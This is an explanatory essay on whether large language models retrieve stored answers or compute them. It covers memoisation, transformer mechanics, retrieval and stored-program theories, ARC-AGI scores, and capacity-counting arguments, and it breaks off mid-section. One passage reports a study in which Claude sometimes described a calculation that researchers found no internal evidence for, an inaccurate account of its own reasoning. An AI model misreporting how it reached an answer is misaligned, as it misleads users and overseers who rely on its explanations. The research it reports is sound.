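# Prompting as memoisation: are a language model's answers looked up or computed?

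## Lookup tables, memoisation and how a model answers a prompt

AI researchers and philosophers disagree about whether a large language model looks up its answers or works them out. Such a model is a program that takes some text, the prompt, and continues it with text that is likely to follow. On one view, training on a vast body of text has stored patterns in the model, and the prompt acts as a key that retrieves whichever pattern fits, much as a program can return a result it saved earlier. On the opposing view, the model carries out some procedure on the prompt, so its answer can be right even if nobody has written it down before.

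Given "36+59=", a language model answers 95. The web is full of small sums, so the model may have stored this one during training, or it may add the numbers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) considered two possible methods for this sum, a memorised addition table and the longhand method children learn at school. It reports that the model instead used parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. Nobody could have learned this from the answer, because all three methods give 95.

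### Saving a result instead of repeating the work

A lookup table is a stored list of inputs, each paired with its output. Before computers, people who needed a sine or a logarithm looked it up in a book of tables that someone else had calculated. Memoisation is a programming technique that fills such a table while the program runs. The program saves the result of a computation under its input and returns it when the same input turns up again.

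The usual example is the factorial. The factorial of 5, written 5!, is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, and a memoised version takes a few lines in the programming language Python:

```
saved = {}

def factorial(n):
    if n in saved:
        return saved[n]
    result = 1 if n == 0 else n * factorial(n - 1)
    saved[n] = result
    return result
```

The table is empty on the first call for 5!, so the program works down to 0!, which is 1 by convention, then multiplies back up, saving six results as it goes. A second call for 5! requires no multiplication. On a call for 7!, the program finds no entry for 7 or 6 but finds 120 for 5, so it needs only two multiplications, 120 × 6 = 720 and 720 × 7 = 5,040.

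Memoisation goes back to early machine learning. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s used what he called rote learning, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks identifies with memoisation. Donald Michie (1968), in *"Memo" Functions and Machine Learning*, wanted computers to use experience to make their own programs more efficient, and proposed building rote learning into the programming language. Popplestone (1998), who wrote the routines for Michie's article, summarises it in *'Memo' Functions and Machine Learning* and quotes the design at length. Each function has a "rule part", a procedure, and a "rote part", a lookup table. The machine chooses between them internally, and each evaluation by rule adds an entry to the rote. Michie's example was a factorial function that kept at most 100 entries. A user who typed in 5 and got 120 could tell which part had supplied the answer only by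 timing the machine.

A rule and a lookup table behave differently when the table does not hold the input. A memoised factorial function falls back on its rule. If the rule is removed and only the six saved results remain, a request for 7! produces an error message or whatever default the programmer chose. The philosopher Cameron Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a multiplication table that runs from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 and so has no answer for 13 × 12. A table could instead return the entry whose input is nearest. This works well for sines, because neighbouring angles have nearly equal sines, but badly for factorials. The stored input nearest to 7 is 5, and 5! is 120, whereas 7! is 5,040, which is 42 times as large.

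A memoised function saves results that its own rule produced, and it keeps the rule, whereas a language model learns from text in which other people had already done the sums. If training stored only their answers, the model is more like the book of sines than Michie's factorial. If the model combines rule and rote, the network contains a rule, and calling it a lookup table is at most half right.

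### What happens between prompt and answer

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words so far by giving every candidate a probability. In practice the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives a high probability to "Charles". Once "Charles" is added to the text, "Darwin" becomes the likely next token. Jurafsky and Martin suggest this works because the training text contains many lists of questions with their answers, and because models can also generalise from other questions about authorship. The dispute over whether answers are looked up or computed is about how much each of these reasons explains.

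Most large language models are transformers, a particular design of neural network. For "36+59=" the steps run roughly as follows. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, perhaps 36, +, 59 and =. The model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, and each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention at a given position reads from that position and all earlier ones, while the feed-forward part works on the current position alone, a division of labour that *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out. Both parts add their result to the vector that is already there. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), put into words, this is a sum of three terms:

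*vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention's contribution + feed-forward contribution*

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The program then draws the next token from these probabilities, which is the last step in the outline of the design in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024).

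A forward pass is one trip through the stack. The vector at "=" starts with no information about 36 or 59, so attention has to bring it in from the earlier positions, and by the last layer the vector must favour 95. In between, the layers might match the pair 36 and 59 against a stored pattern that has 95 attached to it, or they might operate on the digits. The architecture alone does not determine which.

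Training sets a model's weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers it uses to compute its output. An optimisation procedure runs the model over text and adjusts the weights in small steps to make the actual next token more probable. Llama 3.1 405B, an example in Jurafsky and Martin, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the model uses the same ones for a sum, a poem and a question about tax law. It has no file of training text to consult unless its developers connect it to a search tool. The claim that a model looks up an answer is therefore a claim that the multiplications and additions in a forward pass amount to a lookup.

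Each pass through the model yields one token. To get more, the program appends that token to the text and runs the model again. In chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, which every later pass takes as input. For 36+59 it might write that 6+9 is 15, that 1 carries over, and that 3+5+1 is 9. The weights don't change, but the pass that produces 95 can use the carried 1 from the text, whereas a model that answers at once has to do all of the work in one pass. A long problem may in this way be split into steps small enough that a stored item, such as the sum of 6 and 9, is sufficient for each pass.

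Anthropic reports that extended thinking of this kind often gives better answers, though the written steps are poor evidence of what the model computed internally. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the company's researchers found internal activity corresponding to the intermediate step, the square root of 64. On another that required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes described a calculation for which they found no evidence.

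### One function, many algorithms

A function fixes which output goes with which input. Addition, for instance, pairs 36 and 59 with 95. *Defining computation*, a chapter of an online textbook on theoretical computer science, informally defines an algorithm as "a set of instructions for how to compute an output from an input" by way of elementary steps. An algorithm computes a function if following the instructions gives the function's output for every input. More than one algorithm can compute the same function. To add 36 and 59, someone can start at 36 and count up by ones 59 times, use the school method of carrying, or look up the answer in a table with a row for each of the 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers. Michie made the same point about programming languages in 1968, that a function is not the same as the rule for evaluating it or a table of its values.

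A lookup table can compute any function with a finite number of possible inputs. *Syntactic sugar, and computing every function* (2019), a later chapter of the same textbook, proves this by constructing a circuit that stores a list of the outputs for every possible input, with a selector that uses the input as an address. The first bit of the input picks one half of the list, the second bit picks half of what remains, and so on until one entry is left. The proof doesn't depend on any property of the function, so it applies to both addition and a list of random digits, although programs far shorter than the table can compute addition.

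The selector consists of logic gates, so in one sense looking up is computing too. The difference is whether the answers share steps. Each answer in a table has its own entry, so changing the entry for 36+59 leaves 36+58 correct. The school method uses the same carrying step for every sum that needs a carry, so damaging that step makes all of those sums wrong.

The same construction works for language models. A prompt set is the collection of prompts on which someone wants to explain a model's behaviour. Suppose that the model M always gives the same output for the same prompt, as it does when the program picks the most probable token every time. If we run M on each prompt p in the set and record the output M(p), we get a table T with T(p) = M(p) for every p in the set. The table gets the same score as the model and makes the same mistakes, whether the set holds a hundred questions or a million.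 A perfect score in arithmetic could therefore come from a table as well as from a calculator. If the program draws tokens at random, T can store the probabilities instead of a single answer.

Agreement on the prompt set therefore cannot show whether a model looks up its answers or computes them. Researchers can instead examine the model's internals to see whether answers have separate entries or share steps. They can also test inputs outside the set, for which T has no rows. Yetman relies on out-of-distribution tests, which use inputs unlike the training data, because a system that runs on a table should fail them. He regards success on these tests as strong evidence against the table but does not call it diagnostic.

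The caution is justified, if only because a larger table could have held the new inputs too. A model accepts prompts up to some maximum length, from a finite vocabulary, so it can receive only finitely many prompts, and one enormous table would match it on all of them. Nobody could build that table, and no training text could fill it, but passing more tests cannot rule it out logically. Correct answers to new inputs do make the lookup account less plausible, because its defenders must assume a table that training is less and less likely to have produced.

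### Between recall and procedure

Lookup and computation are the ends of a range, and a model may fall at different points on it for different prompts. At the lookup end is verbatim memorisation, in which a model reproduces training text word for word. This is useful only when the prompt calls for that exact text. A stored fact is useful for more prompts, since a model that has stored Austin as the capital of Texas can answer the question in many wordings. Relying on storage is not a flaw here, because the answer can't be calculated.

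A model can also combine facts. When asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, Claude activated the fact that Dallas is in Texas and then connected it to the fact that the capital of Texas is Austin, Anthropic's researchers found. A model could also return "Austin" because its training text contained that exact question. Claude's answer instead took two lookups and a step that joined them, and the joining step would work equally well for another city and state.

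Heuristics are closer to computation. A heuristic is a partial rule that holds for some inputs and raises the score of likely answers. For example, if one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, their sum ends in 5. If one is in the high thirties and the other in the high fifties, their sum is in the nineties. Neither rule gives the answer alone, but together they give 95, because exactly one of any ten consecutive whole numbers ends in 5. The same two kinds of rule would be nearly useless for twenty-digit numbers, since a rough estimate leaves far more than ten candidates.

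A general procedure works for every input in a class, as the school method of addition works for whole numbers of any length. Algorithmic generalisation is when a model gets unseen inputs right by carrying out such a procedure. But even the school method relies partly on stored answers, since children memorise the sums of single digits and use the rule only to combine them.

A network can also both memorise and generalise. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes a result by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, who showed that successful image-recognition networks could memorise a large set of pictures with random labels. Networks of the same kind, trained on the real labels, still classify new pictures well, so a network that could memorise all its training data has not necessarily done so. Memorising can even protect a rule, because a network that stores the penguin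 as an exception need not distort what it has learned about other birds. Recall can also go wrong, and the essay's example is that models often give the memorised solution to a familiar brainteaser even when its logic has been changed to make it easier. According to the essay, such errors may be limited to problems that resemble the brainteaser.

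## What the lookup claim says, from exact tables to stored programs

People who say language models look up their answers disagree about what the models store. Some mean stretches of text, others mean loose associations between similar texts, and others mean small programs that can run on new material. Stored programs can handle prompts that stored text can't, so evidence against one version of the claim may not count against another.

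### Text stitched together from observed sequences

The best-known description comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), where "stochastic" means involving chance. The paper says a language model works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities about how the forms combine and without any reference to meaning.

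A simple program might be trained on only two sentences, "the cat sat down" and "the dog sat on the mat". For each word, it keeps a list of the words that came next. The list for "the" contains "cat", "dog" and "mat", and the list for "sat" contains "down" and "on". If the program starts from "the" and draws each next word at random from these lists, it writes "the cat sat on the mat" with probability 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/3, or 1 in 18, although that sentence isn't in its training text. It can also write "the cat sat on the dog sat down". It has no list for "horse", so it can't continue after that word.

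The key in this table is a single word. In n-gram models, an older kind of language model, the key was usually five words or fewer. Transformers take in much more text, as Bender, Gebru and colleagues acknowledge, and their output can seem coherent over several paragraphs.

Yetman finds two possible claims in their description. On the weaker reading, a model produces text by combining tokens according to how they occur together in the training data. This describes the training task of every language model but doesn't specify how the model performs it. On the stronger reading, the model draws its output at random from a table of token combinations that it learned in training. Only this stronger reading is a lookup claim, because it describes the model's algorithm.

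Bender, Gebru and colleagues may not have meant the stronger claim. They argue that the training data contain only the forms of language, not its meaning, and that readers supply the coherence they find in the output. They would presumably still call a model a parrot if it added perfectly by carrying digits. Other papers come closer to describing a strict lookup table. Yetman quotes Dentella and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that models "do not go beyond reproducing input patterns". He also cites a 2020 paper in which Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model would have to memorise infinitely many stimulus-response pairs to cope with unfamiliar inputs.

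A strict lookup table should fail often. It can answer a new prompt well only if stored sequences happen to join into a good answer. A reworded prompt is a different key, so it may return a different answer or none.

### Retrieval by resemblance

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Subbarao Kambhampati (2024) calls what models do "universal approximate retrieval". He contrasts this with a database, which retrieves its records exactly. A language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, so it isn't guaranteed to return a complete answer even if that answer was in its training data. This process produces both new text and false statements. He likens GPT-3.5 to a 3,001-gram model, which predicts each word from the 3,000 before it. A table with keys that long would almost never contain an exact match, so any retrieval has to rely on similarity.

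Researchers can test this by giving the actions and objects in a block-stacking puzzle arbitrary new names. The renamed puzzle has the same logic but no longer resembles the puzzles in the training text. Ordinary planning software can still solve it, but a system that retrieves by resemblance should do worse. GPT-4 did much worse when Kambhampati's group ran this test.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) also argue in *Position* that if a model only retrieves, the complexity of a problem should be irrelevant to its performance. For example, finding a way to colour a map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour may take a long search, but checking a colouring only requires a look at each border. Checking should therefore be easier for a program that computes. It should be no easier for a model that only retrieves, so there is no reason to expect such a model to notice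 its mistakes when it colours the map wrongly. Kambhampati and colleagues add that a model takes the same time to produce each token however hard the question is, and they think this rules out principled reasoning. That argument is weaker for a model that writes out a chain of thought, since it can use more tokens on a harder problem. They reply that prompting or training a model to do this changes the nature of the original task.

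In *Symbolic and Language Agnostic Large Language Models* (2023), Walid Saba regards large language models as statistical models of regularities in communication and holds that we can learn nothing from them about how language works. According to the title of his 2024 post, they don't even do approximate retrieval, because they just recall "similars". Yetman connects this post with the idea of a fuzzy hash table. An ordinary hash table computes a number from each key and stores the entry in the bucket with that number, so changing one letter of a key normally leads to a different bucket. A fuzzy hash table puts inputs that share features in the same bucket and gives them similar outputs.

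Yetman illustrates this with a program that translates English into French by comparing pairs of adjacent letters. Its bucket for *chat* holds the pairs in "cat" (ca and at), and its bucket for *chaton* holds the pairs in "kitten" (ki, it, tt, te and en). The program has no entry for "kitty", but three of that word's four pairs are in the *chaton* bucket and none are in the *chat* bucket, so it answers *chaton*. An exact table would have no answer. But the program's success depends on the choice of features. "Mitten" shares four pairs with "kitten", one more than "kitty" does, so the program would translate it as *chaton* too.

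If the key encoded meaning instead of spelling, "mittens" and "kittens" would go into different buckets. But then much of the computation would go into making the key, and if the key is complex enough, the lookup claim may explain nothing. Yetman objects that the buckets are plausibly learned representations of the input, in which case a fuzzy hash table is one way of using representations, not an alternative to them.

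Some evidence suggests that models pool similar texts when they store them. *Mosaic Memory* (2024) planted repeated passages in the fine-tuning data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and then measured how reliably the model could be used to detect that a passage had been in the data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.90 for exact copies and 0.87 for copies that differed in four tokens, so near-copies had reinforced one another almost as well as exact ones. This supports the fuzzy picture of storage, though it doesn't show how a model answers a new question.

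The statistician Cosma Shalizi holds a milder version of the lookup claim in *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026), where he calls generative AI "information retrieval and synthesis". He accepts that models memorise some texts, but says they can't memorise everything and that they do more than repeat their training corpus. He thinks they write by formula, and that human culture is also fairly formulaic. For instance, a letter of condolence can be new in every detail and still follow a pattern shared by thousands of earlier letters.

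### Stored programs

A formula with blanks to fill in is already close to a program. François Chollet, in *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, a post from 2023, suggests that programs may be the main thing a language model stores. Chollet, who created the Keras software library, starts from word2vec, a Google system of 2013 that turned words into vectors. Its developers found that they could do arithmetic with the results:

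*V(king) − V(man) + V(woman) ≈ V(queen)*

The difference between "woman" and "man" also turned other male nouns into their female counterparts, so it is an operation that applies to many words rather than a stored fact about queens. Chollet thinks language models contain millions of far more complicated operations, which he calls vector programs.

His example is a prompt that asks the model to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare. The words "rewrite this in the style of" are the program key, which points to a place in the model's store of programs. "Shakespeare" and the user's poem are the inputs. The model fetches the program and runs it on these inputs. If the user has just written the poem, the rewritten version can't already be in the store. The model only needs to have stored a way of changing style and some knowledge of how Shakespeare wrote. If the user asks for Emily Dickinson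 instead, the key stays the same and one input changes.

Michie's memo functions looked up stored results and applied the rule only when they found none. Chollet's model looks up the rule and then applies it, so it still does much of the computation that looking up a result would avoid.

The store is also continuous, so "Lyrically rephrase this text in the style of x" points to a neighbouring place and fetches a slightly different program. The model can interpolate between stored items and return results that were not stored in training, although some of them are false or meaningless. Chollet describes prompt engineering, or trying out wordings to get better answers, as a search through the space of programs. He argues that this search would be unnecessary if the model understood the request, because "rewrite" and "rephrase" convey the same task. This argument is not decisive, since people's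 answers to survey questions also shift with the wording. Chollet offers the database as one mental model among several.

Chollet argues that a model on its own can't write a new program when none of its stored programs fits. In *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, a podcast interview from June 2024, Dwarkesh Patel challenged him with a school problem. In a class of 30, one-fifth of the students are 12, one-third are 13 and one-tenth are 11. How many are some other age? The three groups have 6, 10 and 3 members, which leaves 11 students. Chollet answered that a model can fetch a memorised template for such problems, put in the new numbers and run it. He was willing to call that reasoning, but he distinguished it from assembling a new program on the spot from pieces of old ones, which he considers dramatically harder. He said he would change his mind about language models if he saw enough cases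 of them adapting to a task that was truly new to them.

In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet predicts that a model's success depends on how familiar a problem is and not at all on how complex it is. For some months after its release, ChatGPT answered that 10 kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because the trick question comparing equal weights is common online. Even retrieving the right program may not give the right answer. Chollet thinks that models learn versions of addition that work for some numbers and fail for others.

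Chollet has since narrowed the claim. In 2019 he published ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, each with its own rule so that nobody can memorise the solutions. By the textbook's figures, the scores of language models that did no extra work at test time rose only from 0% to about 10% by 2025, while the models' scale grew about 50,000-fold. But in December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Simon Willison (2024) quoted Chollet as saying, "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3." In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, Chollet still described ordinary models as a store of programs, with the slogan "memorize, fetch, apply".

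Chollet now distinguishes a fixed model that answers at once, which he says only retrieves, from a system that adapts during the test, for example by searching through many chains of reasoning or adjusting its weights to the puzzle. The textbook credits o3 with "signs of genuine fluid intelligence", but objects to its cost. Chollet had already made this exception six months before o3, in the interview with Patel. There he attributed one team's 35% on ARC to fine-tuning its model on each test puzzle, and said that such models got 1% or 2% without this step. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) identifies the defining theme of 2025 as a related method, a loop that improves a program step by step for each task.

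The concession is larger than it looks, because a chain of thought doesn't change the weights, and therefore doesn't change the store. If such a model can adapt to a new puzzle by reading its own notes, then a series of retrievals can produce a procedure that was not in the store. This matters more as scores rise. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test with unfamiliar environments, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The test setup let the model choose which notes to carry forward.

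### Rare tasks and hard tasks

The economist Tom Cunningham leaves the mechanism almost entirely open in *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, a draft from April 2026. He predicts that a model will succeed at a task if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks, and will otherwise fail. He bases this on the assumptions that models have more training data than people and that they generalise worse.

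Cunningham's example is chess and "chmess", which is chess with slightly altered rules. The two games may be about equally hard, but the training data contain far more about chess. A typical person might play chess somewhat better than chmess. Cunningham expects a much larger gap for a language model, because so much of its skill comes from imitation. A task's rarity should therefore predict a model's failures better than a person's. Difficulty may still have some effect on both.

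A rare task may also split into common ones. Hardly anyone has ever asked for the product of 132 and 832 together with the capital of Bolivia, but each half is an ordinary request. Cunningham notes that recent models can do simple splitting of this kind. The multiplication also shows how broadly the theory has to interpret the word "similar". There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and the training data may well not include 132 × 832 = 109,824. A model that gets the product right because of other multiplications in its training data may have learned a method, but Cunningham's theory would still count that as a success for lookup.

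Cunningham applies the same idea to long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that models succeed less often at software tasks that take people longer. A longer task has more parts, so it is more likely to contain a rare one. If each part independently had a 95% chance of being familiar, every part would be familiar in about 90% of two-part tasks but only 36% of twenty-part tasks. Cunningham has marked his passage on METR as needing a fix. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure similarity without looking at the model's score. Otherwise they could explain any success by assuming that the data contained a similar task.

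### Rules that reach beyond the stored cases

Yetman defends the opposing view that models at least sometimes form representations and use them to work out answers. He defines a representation as an internal state that carries information about some feature in a form the model can use. The state must also help cause behaviour that stays reliable when conditions change a little.

One of his examples is Othello-GPT, a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They removed a quarter of the game tree from the training data, then tested the model on ordinary games. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, although a table of the games in its training data would have no rows for many of these positions.

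Yetman's other main example comes from Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who gave a language model sixty colour codes with their names, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. The figure was 36% when they changed all the codes but kept the colours in the same positions relative to one another, and 13% when they paired codes and names at random. The scores are low, but a table of remembered pairs can't easily explain why changing the codes didn't reduce them. Yetman concludes only that models do not always rely on lookup, and accepts that they sometimes do.

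Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, moves some way towards this view for one model in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates symbolic models of its environment, as he had long urged. He adds that nobody yet knows how robust this ability is.

A middle view is that models rely on many partial heuristics. Tom McCoy and colleagues found one in BERT, an earlier language model, as Yetman recounts. BERT tended to judge that a sentence follows from any other sentence containing all its words. This rule correctly infers "the dog slept" from "the dog slept in the garden", but it would also infer "the cat chased the dog" from "the dog chased the cat". BERT did well on common tests, where the rule usually holds, and failed on tests researchers wrote where it doesn't. Such a model can handle a new prompt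 if its rules hold there, but it can fail on a common kind of task if they don't.

Recall and general computation may share circuits, the parts of the network that produce an answer. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studies models that had memorised wrong answers mixed into their training data. The circuits for general answers appeared to lie inside the circuits for memorised ones, so the models seem to have built their memory for the wrong answers on top of the general computation.

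### Where the predictions differ

All these views predict success on a common task in familiar wording, so a good score on one doesn't show which view is right. Their predictions differ in the cases below. Some entries are implications of a view that its holders did not state.

| View | Unseen prompt | Reworded prompt | Rare task | Harder problem of a common kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or stochastic table | Fails unless stored sequences happen to join up | May get an unrelated answer, because the key is different | Fails | Fails unless the table contains that very problem |
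| Approximate retrieval | Gets an answer that fits the most similar stored texts, right or wrong | Does worse as the resemblance to stored text fades, even if the logic stays the same | Gets an answer that suits a similar but commoner task | Difficulty makes no difference in itself |
| Stored programs | Succeeds if a stored program fits | Fetches a slightly different program, with better or worse results | Fails, unless the system can put together a new program during the test | Difficulty makes no difference if the program fits, but the program may be faulty for some inputs |
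| Similar tasks in training | Succeeds if the training data contain similar tasks | No specific prediction | Fails, unless the task splits into common parts | Fails more often if the problem has many parts, since one of them may be rare |
| Many partial heuristics | Succeeds where the rules hold | Changes the answer if different rules now apply | Succeeds if rules from common tasks happen to hold | Fails where the rules stop working, for example with longer numbers |
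| General procedures | Succeeds for the whole class of inputs | Makes no difference if the model still identifies the task | Succeeds if a procedure covers the task | Succeeds if the model has enough steps to finish |

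## What counting and complexity theory rule out

An exact lookup table needs an entry for every input it can answer, so its size can be calculated from the number of inputs. If no model has room for the table, then a model that handles all those inputs must be doing something else. This argument is strong against exact tables but weaker against retrieval by resemblance, which can work with fewer entries. It doesn't apply to a short list of questions whose answers the model may have stored.

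### The size of a table of sums

Suppose a model has to add any two whole numbers from 0 to 999. A table of every answer would have 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 entries. The sums run from 0 to 1,998, so each entry needs about 11 bits, because 2¹¹ is 2,048. The whole table would take about 11 million bits, provided each entry's position identifies its inputs so that they don't have to be stored. For two numbers of up to ten digits, the table would have 10²⁰ entries of about 34 bits each.

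Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model can store by training small GPT-style models on random strings, which left nothing to learn except the strings. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. After training, they calculated how many bits it would still take to write down the strings with the model's help, subtracted this from the strings' total bits, and counted the difference as stored. As they added more strings, the stored total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, tables of sums would need the following numbers of parameters.

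| Numbers to add | Entries | Bits per entry | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 digits | 10⁶ | 11.0 | 3 million |
| Up to 5 digits | 10¹⁰ | 17.6 | 49 billion |
| Up to 6 digits | 10¹² | 20.9 | 5.8 trillion |
| Up to 10 digits | 10²⁰ | 34.2 | 950 million trillion |

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested open-weight models (ones anyone can download) with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. The largest could hold the five-digit table but not the six-digit one, and the ten-digit table is about 600 million times too big for it. Companies don't publish the sizes of their closed models, and Li's estimates of these are only accurate to within a factor of about three, but no plausible error in them would make the ten-digit table fit.

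The capacity figure is also uncertain. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their larger sets of random facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives only about 0.8 for another family of transformers. Morris and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound, since training may not find the best weights. However, a parameter saved as a 16-bit number can't hold more than 16 bits, so the ten-digit table would need at least 2 × 10²⁰ parameters even if every bit were used to store it. Using the same entry for 36+59 and 59+36 would only halve that number.

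Unlike random facts, though, sums follow a pattern that a model can exploit. Basareh and colleagues also trained models on facts with a pattern, for example that if A is B's sibling then B is A's sibling. With well-tuned training, memorising these facts took a smaller model than memorising the same number of random ones. A model could likewise hold all the ten-digit sums in very little space by storing a short description of the whole table, such as the school method of addition, but it would then have to work out each sum from that description. Counting rules out only a table with a separate entry for each sum.

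The model may still lack a fully general method. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, considers an electronic circuit that adds binary numbers of a fixed length. Doubling that length roughly doubles the number of gates the circuit needs, but it squares the number of entries a lookup table would need. Choi says the circuit computes sums but does not "know" addition, a word he reserves for having a single fixed description that works for any length. A model could likewise have learned a method that works for ten-digit numbers but fails for longer ones.

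Unlike a sum, a fact can't be worked out by a method. Li's example is the fact that Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university, started in 2014. If the year could be any of about 500, a model needs around 9 bits to store it. On Li's 1,400 factual questions, larger models did better, but newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Li notes that on general benchmarks, however, a 2026 model with 7 billion parameters can match a 2023 model with 70 billion. Li takes this contrast as a sign that models can compress procedures but not facts. But the newer models may also have trained on more text that resembles the benchmarks, so the contrast is only suggestive.

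A lookup table for conversation would have to be much larger. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10,000ⁿ, or 10⁴ⁿ, strings of n words. At 20 words this is 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a reply to every possible conversation, and Choi calculates that it would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries for conversations of 100 words. Most of those strings are gibberish that the table could leave out, but even with only ten plausible words at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations of 100 words.

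None of this rules out a table for a small prompt set. The answers to a test of 1,000 ten-digit sums take up about 34,000 bits, which would fit in 10,000 parameters. Counting becomes useful when the tester picks the sums at random after training. If the 1.6-trillion-parameter model stored nothing but ten-digit sums, it could hold fewer than two in a billion of them. A random test of a hundred sums would have about a one in six million chance of including any stored sum. A model that got most of them right would not be reading the answers from an exact table, but the test would not show how it was producing them.

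### An encoder can do all the work

A defender of lookup can reply that the key is not the prompt itself. The model first turns the prompt p into an encoded key E(p), then looks this up in a table T:

*M(p) = T(E(p))*

The size of the table now depends on the encoder E. If the encoder passes on two ten-digit numbers unchanged, the table needs 10²⁰ entries. If it always puts the larger number first, the table needs about half as many. A better encoder goes through the numbers column by column. Each key consists of two digits and a carry, so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 keys. For 36+59, the key (6, 9, 0) returns 5 with 1 to carry, and then (3, 5, 1) returns 9 with nothing to carry. This table would fit in a few hundred parameters and works for numbers of any length, but it also needs a rule for moving to the next column with the carry. The encoder could even add the numbers itself and use the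 sum as the key. The table would then map each sum to itself, so removing it would not change the answers.

If nothing limits the encoder, any model is a lookup table. Someone could call a transformer's final matrix (about 128,000 rows in Llama 3.1 8B) the table and everything before it the encoder. That description would be true even of a transformer that did long division without error.

The claim that a prompt works as a key is therefore informative only if the encoder does much less than the task requires. Counting shared letter pairs meets this condition for translation because it is simple and requires no knowledge of French. Yetman discusses a similar problem with probes, which are networks that researchers train to detect a feature from a model's internal state. A probe more complex than the model might compute the feature itself, so researchers keep probes small. An account of a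 model as a table must likewise keep the encoder simple.

Yetman objects that the buckets of a fuzzy hash table are already learned representations. He defines representation in terms of robust behaviour, and by that definition his objection only partly succeeds. In the program that translates by letter pairs, the *chaton* bucket represents a spelling pattern, since any word with enough of the right pairs lands in it, but it does not represent kittens, as the program's mistake with "mitten" shows.

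The objection therefore counts against the view that fuzzy lookup needs no representations. It doesn't refute the view that models retrieve by surface resemblance, since such retrieval would work by representing surface features. If the buckets tracked meaning, the dispute would again be about how much the encoder does.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a model's encoder almost never saves space by giving equivalent prompts the same key. Under their assumptions, two different prompts produce different vectors at the last token with probability one. Their proof treats the distance between the two vectors as a function of the model's weights. Because transformers are built from smooth operations, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that random starting weights have zero probability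 of landing in. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts, and they show that training doesn't move the weights into that set.

Real models round their numbers, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) points out, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to them. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore also searched for collisions. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of six models and found none. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions.

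Because every prompt has its own vector, a table keyed on these exact vectors would have as many rows as a table of the prompts themselves. To save space, a model has to treat different vectors alike, as both retrieval by resemblance and a general procedure do. The result doesn't favour lookup, because a calculator that displays the inputs beside the answer is also in a different state for every sum, even though it computes its answers.

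### Similarity to training examples

Another mathematical result seems to show that all trained networks retrieve by resemblance. It concerns kernel machines, an older kind of learning program that keeps training examples and compares each new input with them. The output is a weighted sum:

*output for x = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + b*

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the training examples, the kernel K measures how similar two inputs are, and training sets the numbers a₁, a₂ and b. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a model's weights in small steps. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that a model trained this way approaches this form as the steps shrink toward zero. He describes a kernel machine as a method that "simply memorizes the data and uses it directly for prediction".

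The proof is a kind of bookkeeping. When a training step adjusts the weights to improve the output for one example, it also shifts the output for every other input. The shift is larger for inputs whose outputs depend on the weights in a similar way, so Domingos uses this as his measure of similarity:

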